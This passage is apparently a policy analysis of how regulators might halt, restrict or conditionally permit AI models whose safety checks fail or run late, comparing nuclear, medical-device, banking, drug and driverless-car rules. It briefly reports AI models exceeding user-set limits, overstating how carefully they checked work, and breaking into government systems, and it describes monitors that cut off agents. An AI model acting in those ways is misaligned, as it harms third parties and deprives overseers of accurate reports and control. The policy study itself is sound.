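OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. This is the clearest failed verification among these cases. The model was less prone than its predecessor to taking shortcuts, which engineers call laziness. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had set or for telling them accurately what it had done (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, 2026).

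This standard was stricter than the Preparedness Framework's tests for catastrophic risk. A model that exaggerates how carefully it checked a spreadsheet is unlikely to cause deaths, but the exaggeration is worrying if the model works unsupervised for hours, because the people overseeing it rely partly on its own reports.

OpenAI had other reasons to look careful that week. It was apologising because its models had broken into Australian government websites, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. Such an order would have been close to a court-made "stop unless verified" rule. Nobody outside the company can tell how much this pressure influenced the decision.

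The cancellation also caused fairly little disruption, because GPT-6 Astra remained in service. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Customers went without some improvement of that kind for a few weeks, whereas Fable 5's users lost a model they had already built into their work, at a few hours' notice. A default that applies before release will usually cause less disruption each time it fires than one that applies to models already in use.

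### How often did "cannot rule out" lead to a halt?

| Case | Outcome of the check | Action | Length | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Inconclusive | Released with stronger safeguards | No announced delay | None needed |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Failed, in the government's view; Anthropic disagreed | Withdrawn from all users | 19 days | Government approval, with no published criteria |
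| Mythos 5, June 2026 | No separate finding published | Withdrawn from all users | 14 days for some US organisations, longer for others | Government approval, with no published criteria |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Not published | Release staggered at the government's request | About two weeks | Not published |
| OpenAI training after the Hugging Face breach, July–August 2026 | Failed | Reinforcement learning paused; largest run held back | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Secure training systems, wider monitoring, evidence from smaller runs |
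| Astra, August 2026 | Inconclusive, then confirmed Critical | Some work paused; release held back | 27 days from announcement to release | Stricter controls; safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Failed | Training, evaluation and tool use paused | At most 11 days | Gap closed and further red-teaming |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failed | Release cancelled | Permanent; replacement after 50 days | None |

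None of these cases was clearly a missed check, though the GPT-5.6 case may have been one. This is what one would expect without a statute, because a company can move a deadline it sets for itself.

Developers could not rule out a dangerous level of ability in four cases, counting the two models that OpenAI treated as High. All four cases ended in release with stronger safeguards. Only Astra's case involved a halt, which was partial. The uncertainty also contributed to changes in developers' rules. Anthropic cited unclear thresholds when it revised its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework, partly because of what it had seen in Astra.

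Even in a random sample, no cancellations in four cases would be compatible with a true cancellation rate of about one in two. These four cases are not a random sample, because companies choose what to announce, and a model that a developer quietly shelved after an unclear test would not appear. The count may also understate how common inconclusive results are. Once a developer has put one model at a stricter level, it tends to put the next one there too, so it has no reason to announce the same doubt again.

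A statute that required proof of the dangerous ability's absence would have stopped all four models on their release dates. If the statute had accepted adequate safeguards instead, all four might have passed, but only if the regulator agreed with the developer about what was adequate.

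## What did other industries do when proof of safety came late?

No law has yet shut down a group of AI models because their safety checks were late, but regulators of nuclear reactors and medical devices have faced similar situations. In both fields, the rules would have stopped the use of many reactors and devices that nobody had found unsafe, and the authorities changed the rules. The EU later postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before those duties took effect.

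### A missed test at a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant's licence requires its operators to test standby equipment, such as emergency diesel generators and backup cooling pumps, at fixed intervals, often weekly or monthly. These tests are called surveillances.

Until 1987, the standard licence terms for nuclear reactors in the United States treated a missed test much like a failed one. An operator could run a test late by up to 25% of the interval, or about a week for a monthly test. After that, if someone had left a pump test off the schedule, the operator had to treat the pump as broken. For some equipment, the licence allowed only one or two hours to fix the problem, which could be too short to run the test. The operator then had to start shutting down and had 37 hours to reach cold shutdown.

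Denton (1987), in *Proposed Generic Letter for Short-Term Technical Specification Improvements*, explained why this could make a plant less safe. Harold Denton headed the reactor office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants. Shutting down a reactor changes conditions throughout the plant and can cause an upset that requires the equipment in question. The staff would probably be rushing to test that equipment at the same time, because finishing the test would let them call off the shutdown.

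The NRC adopted the main idea in June 1987 in Generic Letter 87-09, *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications*. The letter calls it "overly conservative" to assume that untested equipment is broken, since the vast majority of tests find that equipment works. The NRC invited operators to amend their licences to allow up to 24 hours to complete a missed test before a shutdown rule applied.

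The grace period applied only while the test result was missing. The ordinary time limit for repairs began as soon as the pump failed the test, or when the 24 hours ran out without a test. Under Denton's draft, missing the test was still a violation that the operator had to report and the NRC could punish. The agency could hold the operator responsible for its carelessness without stopping the reactor.

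### From 24 hours to a full test interval

The NRC had set the grace period for a missed test at 24 hours by engineering judgement, because it lacked the tools to work out a suitable delay for each case. By 2001 it thought operators had such tools. A Federal Register notice that June proposed extending the grace period to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever was longer. Under the proposal, an operator that missed a monthly test would have up to another month to do it.

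The notice includes a formula for the risk. If standby equipment develops faults at a constant rate *λ* and operators test it at intervals of *T*, the average chance that it won't work when needed is about *q* = ½*λT*. If a pump develops a fault once in 1,000 days on average and operators test it every 30 days, the chance is 1.5%. Testing a day late raises it to 1.55%, and skipping a test doubles it to 3%.

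To use the longer delay, the operator had to do the test at the first reasonable opportunity and, if the delay exceeded 24 hours, evaluate and manage the added risk. It could not use the delay for equipment it knew was broken, or to test less often for convenience. It also had to record every missed test in its corrective action programme, so that inspectors could see whether the number was growing. The NRC expected little added risk because operators missed only a very small fraction of their tests. It acknowledged that the risk could become significant if they began to miss many more, or if several systems were untested or broken at the same time.

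The NRC approved the longer period for plants including Byron and Braidwood in Illinois. Under the 1987 terms, an operator that needed more than a day had to ask the NRC for relief. The change let operators evaluate the risk themselves, and inspectors could review the evaluation afterward.

A later change extended the grace period to tests that an operator had never done. This was a bigger concession than the one in 1987, because such tests have no record of past passes. The NRC approved the model text in 2016, and Exelon Generation's *Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-529* (2017) requested the change for 12 power stations. Operators could use the grace period only if they had a reasonable expectation that the equipment would pass, whereas the rule thirty years earlier had presumed that untested equipment was broken.

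### Permission to break the licence

If a grace period isn't enough, the NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, a promise not to enforce a particular licence condition for a short time. An operator can request one if there is no time to amend the licence and obeying the condition would, for example, force a shutdown with no safety benefit.

*Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), part of the NRC's enforcement manual, puts the burden of proof on the operator. The operator must explain what caused the problem, why it could not reasonably have avoided it, and what it will do to reduce the risk in the meantime. It must also show that the waiver adds no more than a minimal risk. The numerical guideline for core damage is an added probability of at most 1 in 2 million over the whole waiver period, though a sound qualitative argument can be enough. NRC staff make their own risk assessment,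 and a regional administrator decides with the agreement of headquarters. Waivers of more than five days should be rare.

If the NRC has not decided on a waiver request by the time the licence requires a shutdown, the operator must shut down, so a waiver can't be granted by default. Under the manual, operators also should not wait until a waiver is the only option left, and they can't get one for planned maintenance.

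NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion* explains that even when the agency issues a notice, it will normally still take enforcement action over any violations that led to the problem.

Waivers have become fairly rare. NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* has 20 entries for 2003 and 71 for the following 22 years, about three a year for a fleet of roughly 100 reactors. The longer grace period may have contributed to the drop, but many requests concern broken equipment rather than missed tests. The list shows only two denials, one in 2012 and one in 2013. Waivers are harder to get than this suggests, because operators discuss problems with NRC staff first and may never file a weak request.

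A regulator can waive a required shutdown when it would harm the people who depend on the service. NRC's *Revisions to Staff Guidance on Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2001) gives the example of a plant operator who discovers a missed test during severe weather, when the power grid is unstable. Testing with the reactor running might trip it, and shutting it down for the test would also take power from the grid. The NRC could let the operator delay the test until the emergency was over, accepting a small increase in radiological risk. Most weather-related requests involved a missed test, a badly scheduled one or broken equipment, so the agency urged operators to finish their tests well before bad weather arrived.

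In 1994 the NRC found that its staff were applying the waiver policy inconsistently. Two reviews, one by the agency's inspector general, concluded that the staff had generally followed procedure and had sound safety reasons, according to the NRC's *Issue 180*. The agency kept the policy but issued clearer guidance in 1995.

### Medical devices: too few assessors for the deadline

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 tightened rules that had failed to stop a French company, PIP, from selling breast implants filled with industrial silicone. It required new certificates even for many devices that had been in use for years. Most devices certified under the old rules could stay on the market until their certificates expired or until 26 May 2024, whichever came first. After that, the manufacturer needed a new certificate, which only a notified body could issue.

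Figures that notified bodies gave the European Commission showed that most manufacturers would miss the deadline. In spring 2022 about 22,800 old certificates were still valid, and roughly 17,000 of them were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. At that pace, the notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline. If each new certificate had replaced one old one, about 70% of the old certificates would have lapsed without a replacement. This estimate is rough because manufacturers could combine certificates and planned to withdraw some products anyway.

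One cause was a shortage of assessors, known as notified bodies. They had to qualify again under the stricter rules, and only 36 had done so by January 2023. An assessment often took more than a year. The Commission also found that many manufacturers were poorly prepared, so more assessors alone would not have solved the problem.

National authorities first tried reinterpreting the existing law. Article 97 of the Regulation lets an authority give a manufacturer a reasonable period to correct a breach that poses no unacceptable risk. In December 2022 the authorities' coordination group agreed on how to apply this enforcement power to devices whose old certificates had expired before the new ones were ready. In effect, this let manufacturers keep selling devices that did not yet comply with the rules.

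The legislators then changed the deadline itself. Regulation (EU) 2023/607, adopted in March 2023, gave high-risk devices, including most implants, until the end of 2027 and lower-risk ones until the end of 2028. To qualify, a device had to:

- continue to meet the old rules;
- have no significant change in its design or intended purpose;
- pose no unacceptable risk to health or safety.

The manufacturer also had to set up a quality management system under the new rules and apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024, then sign an agreement with one by 26 September. A company that did nothing could still lose market access on the original date.

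These conditions made the extension much better than a plain delay. Officials could easily check whether a manufacturer had applied and signed, and the earlier date for high-risk devices encouraged assessors to deal with those first. But the conditions only required a company to have begun the process, not to show that its device met the new standard. Meanwhile, patients had to rely on certificates issued under rules that legislators had already judged too weak.

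The extension was also unfair to companies that had paid for early certification. The legislators had already delayed the Regulation's start by a year in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2024 they gave more time to makers of diagnostic tests, who faced similar problems under a separate regulation. A company that watched all this could reasonably conclude that the EU extends deadlines when enough companies miss them.

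### The AI Act: no standard to test against

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 in fields the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU's legislators delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and the standards are supposed to turn such phrases into something an engineer can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering them. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act and approve notified bodies.

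Companies don't legally need the standards to comply, but a system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Without them, a provider has to interpret the requirements itself and hope that regulators agree. The problem is worse in biometrics, where a provider with no official standards to apply must go to a notified body. The missing standards would therefore have increased demand for these assessors when few were available.

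In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start a fixed time after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the dates above. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's version would have avoided enforcing rules before anyone could test against them. But companies help write the standards, and those that benefited from delay would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive but risk another postponement if the standards are late again.

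The delay may also exempt some systems permanently. In general, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply eventually. A hiring program that goes on sale in early 2027 would have needed a conformity assessment under the original date, but now it may never need one. The medical device extension, by contrast, required each manufacturer to apply for assessment.

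### When an extension is justified

| | Reactor tests, 1987 | Medical devices, 2023 | AI Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why proof was late | Scheduling mistakes | Too few assessors; unprepared manufacturers | Missing standards; late authorities |
| Existing evidence of safety | Regular tests, nearly all passed | An older certificate and experience in use | Varies; no official check required |
| Extra time | Up to 24 hours | Until the end of 2027 or 2028 | 12 to 16 months |
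| Condition for more time | Do the missing test | Apply, sign an agreement and keep to the old rules | None |

In all three cases, authorities weakened the consequence of a missing check when enforcing it would have affected many systems at once or caused harm of its own. Legislators considering a shutdown default for AI should expect the same pressure. If 60 of 100 models are about to miss a deadline, authorities will probably postpone it.

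That can be the right decision. The 1987 change corrected a rule that had treated a missed test as a failed one, even though the equipment almost certainly worked and shutting down carried its own risks. The delay was short, and the operator still had to do the test. The old rule seems to have achieved nothing that a fine for missing the test would not have.

The medical device extension is harder to judge. Withdrawing thousands of devices could have harmed patients, and most of the devices had been in use for years. But the legislators had adopted the new rules because they did not trust the old certificates, and then relied on those certificates for several more years. The strongest defence of the extension is that no amount of pressure in early 2023 could have produced enough qualified assessors by May 2024.

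The AI Act postponement is the weakest of the three as a safety measure. It was reasonable not to enforce requirements that nobody yet knew how to test, but legislators could have asked for something in return, such as making providers register their systems and submit a provisional assessment by the original date. Instead, a provider that had prepared for August 2026 got the same extra time as one that had done nothing.

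The earlier argument for a strict default was that the threat of losing a product makes companies produce evidence. Each unconditional extension makes that threat less credible at the next deadline. The NRC limited this problem by deciding waivers case by case and still punishing the underlying violations. The medical device law limited it to some extent by requiring an application. A blanket postponement treats a company that could not finish in time the same as one that never tried.

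### Where the reactor comparison fails

The NRC's approach depends on knowledge that AI regulators lack. Engineers know how a pump fails and have decades of records to estimate *λ* from, so they can calculate roughly how much risk an extra month adds. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for a new frontier model. Its predecessors' records are of limited use, because the new model's additional abilities are often the reason for testing it.

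A reactor test is also quick and usually decisive. A pump passes if it starts and delivers enough water, and 24 hours is generally enough to find out. An AI safety test may be inconclusive because no available method can determine whether the system is safe. More time helps much less in that case, and a developer could use up a grace period of any length without getting closer to a pass.

A hidden fault also has different consequences in a plant than in an AI model. A broken backup pump does harm only if the plant needs it before someone discovers the fault, and plants often have a second pump. A model with a dangerous ability and weak safeguards is available to every user from its first day, including people looking for that ability. In the earlier example, where assessors had time for only 70 of 100 models, a grace period for the other 30 would leave an average of 1.5 dangerous models running.

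Finally, the best argument for letting a reactor run is that shutting it down is risky, even though operators have a detailed procedure and practise it. Pausing a model's servers creates no such physical danger at the data center, but it can endanger those who depend on the model, such as the hospital and the power grid described earlier. For most other uses, a pause would mean lost work and revenue, which may be a good reason to wait, though not a safety reason.

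The comparison works best when an assessor needs only a few more days to finish a routine yearly recheck of an unchanged model that has passed before. It works least well for the first check of a model more capable than any before it.

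## Can graduated responses and conditional deployment do the job instead?

A grace period gives a developer more time but leaves the model running as before. Graduated responses and conditional deployment change how the model runs while its safety is in doubt. A graduated response is a set of increasingly severe measures, matched to the evidence and the danger. Conditional deployment lets the model operate within limits while the developer gathers more evidence.

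*AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) argues that the June action against Anthropic's models shows why officials need intermediate options. The government had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

### The measures in the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's own bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act, lists these measures:

- throttling the model, by slowing its output, limiting user access or reducing its computing power;
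- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

Throttling works against harm that grows with volume. If criminals use a model to write scam messages, running it at a tenth of the speed cuts their output to roughly a tenth. Throttling does almost nothing to stop someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen and can wait an hour for it.

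Disabling a capability suits a narrow danger better. A developer can block biology questions, or take away an agent's web browser, without affecting people who use the model for translation. The flaw that Amazon reported in Fable 5 concerned code analysis, so blocking that one use might have been enough while Anthropic built its new classifier. But officials would have had to trust a new block just after an old one failed.

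Suspension and shutdown both stop the whole model, and the bill doesn't explain how they differ. Moving to a backup is more a way to make the other measures bearable for a hospital or a utility than a separate level of severity.

The bill requires less than Lieu's description of it suggests. He calls the response graduated by design, with a shutdown only when nothing less will do. Under the text, the Secretary of Homeland Security need only consider requiring developers to have the technical means for graduated steps. Those steps would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, and an alarming test result could count as such evidence. But the Secretary's emergency power begins only after an incident has occurred, so a developer could have the means to throttle a dangerous model while no official had clear authority to order it. The bill also doesn't require officials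 to try a smaller step first, although any emergency order must be proportionate.

### Matching the measure to the result

The bill doesn't connect its measures to the outcome of a safety check. One sensible way to do so would be:

| Outcome of the check | First measure | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Disable the dangerous capability if outside testers have already tried to get round the block; otherwise suspend the model and move critical users to a backup | Someone gets round the block |
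| Inconclusive because the model did alarmingly well | Restrict the capability to vetted users | Further tests point to danger, or the permit expires |
| Inconclusive because the test was too small | Disable the capability for the general public | The developer doesn't start a larger test on time |
| Missed because the assessor was late | Allow no new users or tools during a short extension | The extension ends |
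| Missed because the developer withheld access | Suspend the model | The developer still refuses |

In the biological-weapon example from the start, a developer had until 1 March to pass a trial with volunteers. A graduated version of that rule might say:

If the model has not passed by 1 March, the developer must block biology requests from everyone except vetted laboratories. The developer must start a trial with at least 1,500 people per group by 1 April. Permission to run the model ends on 1 September unless it has passed. If any trial shows that the model fails, the developer must suspend it until outside testers have attacked the block for 500 hours without success.

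If the model failed verification, the developer would have to suspend it, but could restore it for other uses once the block had withstood the attack. If the result were inconclusive, translators and programmers would keep full access, and biology students would lose access to part of the model for a few months.

When a check is missed, the revised rule requires a larger trial than the one planned, because the planned trial was almost certainly too small to clear even a harmless model. A short extension to finish it would probably turn a missed check into an inconclusive one.

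The block also helps the trial. Volunteers in the comparison group are supposed to work without the model, and they can't secretly get its help at home if it refuses biology questions from the public, though they could still use a competitor's model.

### What a restriction has to achieve

The earlier example of 100 models shows when a restriction is better than a full stop. Two dangerous models clearly failed, and 38 models passed. About 60 had an inconclusive or missed check, and fewer than 3 of those were dangerous. Suppose a restriction costs a tenth as much as a full stop, and the regulator stops the two that failed, restricts the 60 and lets the rest run. As before, *L*/*C* is the harm averted by stopping a dangerous model, divided by the cost of one stop. The table gives total losses as multiples of *C*.

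| *L*/*C* | Stop if found dangerous | Stop unless verified | Graduated, if restrictions avert 80% of the harm | Graduated, if they avert 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| 50 | 152 | 74 | 48 | 130 |
| 200 | 602 | 112 | 168 | 498 |

If restrictions avert 80% of the harm, the graduated rule has the smallest loss at a ratio of 10 or 50. At 200, the remaining harm outweighs the savings, and "stop unless verified" does better. The switch happens at a ratio of about 98, or about 24 if restrictions avert only 20% of the harm.

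A regulator therefore needs to know how well the restriction works. That is also a safety claim, but usually a narrower one than the claim that the model is safe. Testers can attack a block on biology questions for a set number of hours, or check that an agent has no network connection. But a regulator who restricts a model without testing the restriction may expect the results in the table's second-to-last column and get those in the last.

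### Prompt corrective action in US banking

American bank regulators use a graduated response called prompt corrective action, which requires stricter measures as a bank's capital falls. Congress created it in 1991 in response to critics who blamed regulators for acting too late and too gently against failing banks in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left after selling its assets and paying its debts. Losses reduce it, and if it runs out, the deposit insurance fund may have to pay.

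GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds then in force. The main ratio compares capital with assets, after weighting the assets for risk.

| Category | Threshold in 2011 | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Limits on some unstable sources of funding |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
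| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stricter measures, which can include replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Banks in the first four categories also had to meet two other capital ratios, and a shortfall on any one of the three could put a bank in a lower category.

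The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of this system. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse. Of these, 270 failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had clearly recovered by the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without ever falling below the thresholds.

Prompt corrective action did little to reduce losses from bank failures. The median loss was 27.7% of assets at failed banks that had gone through it and 29.1% at those that had not. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that it reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

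One reason is that a bank's capital falls only when the bank recognises a loss, which happens after borrowers have stopped paying. At the end of 2007, bad loans already amounted to 3.2% of assets at banks that would later fail, compared with 1.0% at healthy ones. Many banks then deteriorated too fast for a gradual response. Of the 270 banks that failed, 40% entered the system at one of its two lowest levels, and nearly half had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters.

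Bank regulators often saw trouble coming. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. Regulators could have acted when they listed the banks, but often didn't. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days.

*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, reached a similar conclusion. Regulators struggled to restrain risky banks while the risks were still profitable. But it also credits the mandatory steps with limiting regulators' freedom to ignore problems, and with keeping troubled banks from taking bigger risks to try to recover. Both reviews recommended considering earlier triggers, such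 as poor loan quality or dependence on one kind of lending.

Supervisors were still slow to act more than a decade later. They had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action before both failed in March 2023. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports an estimated net loss to the insurance fund of $3.2 billion. It also reports that the Federal Reserve had not finished an early-intervention rule that Congress had wanted in force by January 2012.

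An AI law could easily repeat this mistake of relying on a late signal. The Kill Switch Act's emergency power requires a confirmed incident, which is an even later signal than a bank's falling capital. Earlier signals might include agents that try to exceed their permissions, jailbreaks that almost work, or a developer that misses the start date of a test. None of these is as well understood as a bad loan, and AI has no single measure comparable to a capital ratio.

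Earlier triggers also cause more false alarms. GAO describes the same trade-off for banks, where a more sensitive trigger would catch more troubled banks but burden more healthy ones. The best argument for a graduated response is that a regulator can justify a mild first step, such as freezing the number of users for two weeks, on weak evidence. A regulator whose only option is a shutdown will tend to wait for strong evidence, which may arrive after the harm.

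### How to design a conditional permit

A graduated response takes permissions away from a running model as concern grows. Conditional deployment starts with few permissions and adds more as evidence arrives. Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that repairs software, but its test for hacking ability was inconclusive. A permit could look like this:

| Condition | Terms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
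| Users | 50 approved companies | Keeps out most attackers |
| Tools | The agent works on copies of code, with no outside network access | Limits what a mistake can reach |
| Monitoring | Separate software reads the logs and cuts off the agent if it attempts a forbidden connection | Catches problems that tests missed |
| Expiry | Six months, unless the regulator renews | Makes delay costly for the developer |
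| Evidence | A larger test starts before release, with results due in months two and five | Gives the regulator a basis for its decision |

The expiry date matters most, because a permit that lapses by itself gives the developer a reason to finish the test. If the permit lasted until an official revoked it, the developer could profit from a slow test. When the assessor causes the delay, the regulator could renew the permit once on the same terms, so that the agent keeps running but the developer can't add customers.

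A small group of users makes the expiry date more credible. An official can switch off a product with 50 customers much more easily than one with 50 million. Limiting the number of users reduces both the possible harm and the pressure for a waiver.

Developers already use some of these conditions. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, and OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group. But each company wrote its own conditions and decided when to relax them.

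### Accelerated approval of medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a form of conditional deployment since 1992. Accelerated approval, which began as a response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before proving that patients benefit. The company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial.

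The FDA estimates that the accelerated approval pathway brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years earlier, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), an industry analysis.

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers the 344 accelerated approvals granted up to December 2024, counting each disease separately when one drug treats several. Of these, 189 had become full approvals, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were still open. Most of the open ones were less than five years old, so they weren't necessarily late.

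Full approval does not guarantee that a drug has demonstrated a clinical benefit. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports on 46 cancer approvals with at least five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63% of them to full approval, but only 43% of the 46 had demonstrated a clinical benefit. The FDA also loses much of its leverage over the company once it converts an approval. An AI permit could go wrong in the same way if a developer promised to show that its model was safe and the regulator later accepted a good score on a related benchmark instead.

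Many confirmatory trials ran late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found unfinished trials for 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted through 2021. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials five to nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, spent over $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

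Withdrawal was slow, too. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, studied 167 cancer approvals, 31 of which were withdrawn. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. With so few withdrawals, the gap is uncertain, and drugs with an early trial may have differed in other ways, but a trial that starts sooner should produce results sooner. Nine of the 31 approvals were withdrawn because the confirmatory data had never arrived.

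Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took much longer to withdraw. The FDA approved it in 2011. Its confirmatory study ended in 2019, 64 months overdue according to BioPharma Dive, and failed to show a benefit. Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over confirmatory trials. The agency may now require a trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterward. It can also specify conditions such as enrolment targets, and use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial with due diligence. But the law uses the word "may", so the FDA can still approve a drug whose trial has not begun.

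It is too early to credit the reform with faster withdrawals. Half of all withdrawals up to May 2022 had come since January 2021, so withdrawals were already speeding up before the law changed. Results since then vary. The FDA withdrew its approval of Pepaxto, a cancer drug, in February 2024, three years after granting it, because the confirmatory trial had shown more deaths. Ocaliva, a liver drug, stayed on the market from 2016 until late 2025. For the lung cancer drug Lumakras, the FDA refused full approval but left the accelerated approval in place and ordered another trial, due by February 2028.

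For AI, the trial should be running before release, and permission to deploy should expire automatically. Accelerated approval doesn't expire, so a company whose trial is late can keep selling the drug until it withdraws it voluntarily or the FDA completes a withdrawal. Early release can also make the evidence harder to collect, because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor. An AI trial can face a similar problem, since it needs a comparison group that doesn't already use the model.

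Drugs given accelerated approval must still meet the FDA's usual safety standards, and the main thing left to confirm is their benefit. An unverified AI model may have obvious benefits, but its safety is unknown. Any harm from a drug also falls mostly on the patient who takes it, after a doctor has explained the risk, whereas a model that helps someone make a weapon harms people who never agreed to the risk. An AI permit therefore needs tighter limits on use than an accelerated approval has.

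### Driverless cars in California

For years, California could respond to unsafe driverless cars only by suspending or revoking the company's permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took action against only two manufacturers.

One was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, shortly after another state agency let Cruise expand its paid service to all hours, its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to take all the cars off the road, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

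On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, after allegations that the company had shown video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

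The smaller fleet did not prevent the crash. Halving the number of cars roughly halves the chance that one of them meets a particular situation, but every remaining car runs the same software. Throttling an AI model likewise reduces exposure to a fault without repairing it.

Rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV impose partial restrictions itself. It can reduce a fleet, require a human in the vehicle, or limit the areas, roads, weather or hours in which the cars operate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists speed limits. The manufacturer can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem, which is a clearer way to resume normal operation than most of the AI bills provide.

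The rules also require companies to test in stages before release. A company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and then prepare a safety case before offering a commercial service. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. These distances provide limited evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a serious crash would show only that such crashes probably happen less than once in about 17,000 miles.

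California has also addressed the problem of late signals by requiring companies to report hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic. The DMV had previously learned about stuck cars from social media and the news. Enforcement is weaker for individual offences. Police can give a manufacturer a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no specified penalty and, according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV would do with one.

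### Objections

Critics of graduated responses can point out that small steps give officials an excuse to postpone a large one. The Cruise case partly supports them, since the DMV chose a voluntary cut and the serious crash followed within weeks. A law can reduce this risk by putting a time limit on each step and letting officials skip steps. For example, suspension could follow automatically if the developer has not fixed the problem after 30 days of restricted use. But the DMV wouldn't necessarily have stopped Cruise earlier if the small steps hadn't existed, because it already had the power to suspend the company in August and was reluctant to use it.

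Conditions may also go unenforced. The late drug trials show that a duty to produce evidence can become a formality once a product is on sale. Automatic expiry helps, but officials can postpone an expiry date just as they can postpone a shutdown deadline. The law could therefore allow only one renewal, require missed milestones to be published, and bar the developer from adding users until it catches up. The regulator would also need inspectors to check, for example, that a system approved for 50 users isn't serving 5,000, and a regulator without enough staff to test models on time may not have enough for this either.

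The hardest objection to graduated responses is that AI can do harm too fast for a sequence of official decisions. Lieu notes that the OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach carried out tens of thousands of actions. Prompt corrective action was already too slow for banks that failed within two quarters, and an agent can do serious damage in an afternoon. Deciding the steps in advance and letting software take the first one would partly solve this problem. A monitor can revoke an agent's credentials as soon as the agent tries to reach a forbidden server, and people can decide afterward whether to restore them.

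Automatic cutoffs work only if the monitor can detect the danger and the damage happens through a connection the developer controls. They can't retrieve dangerous instructions that a user has already copied.

### When to stop at once

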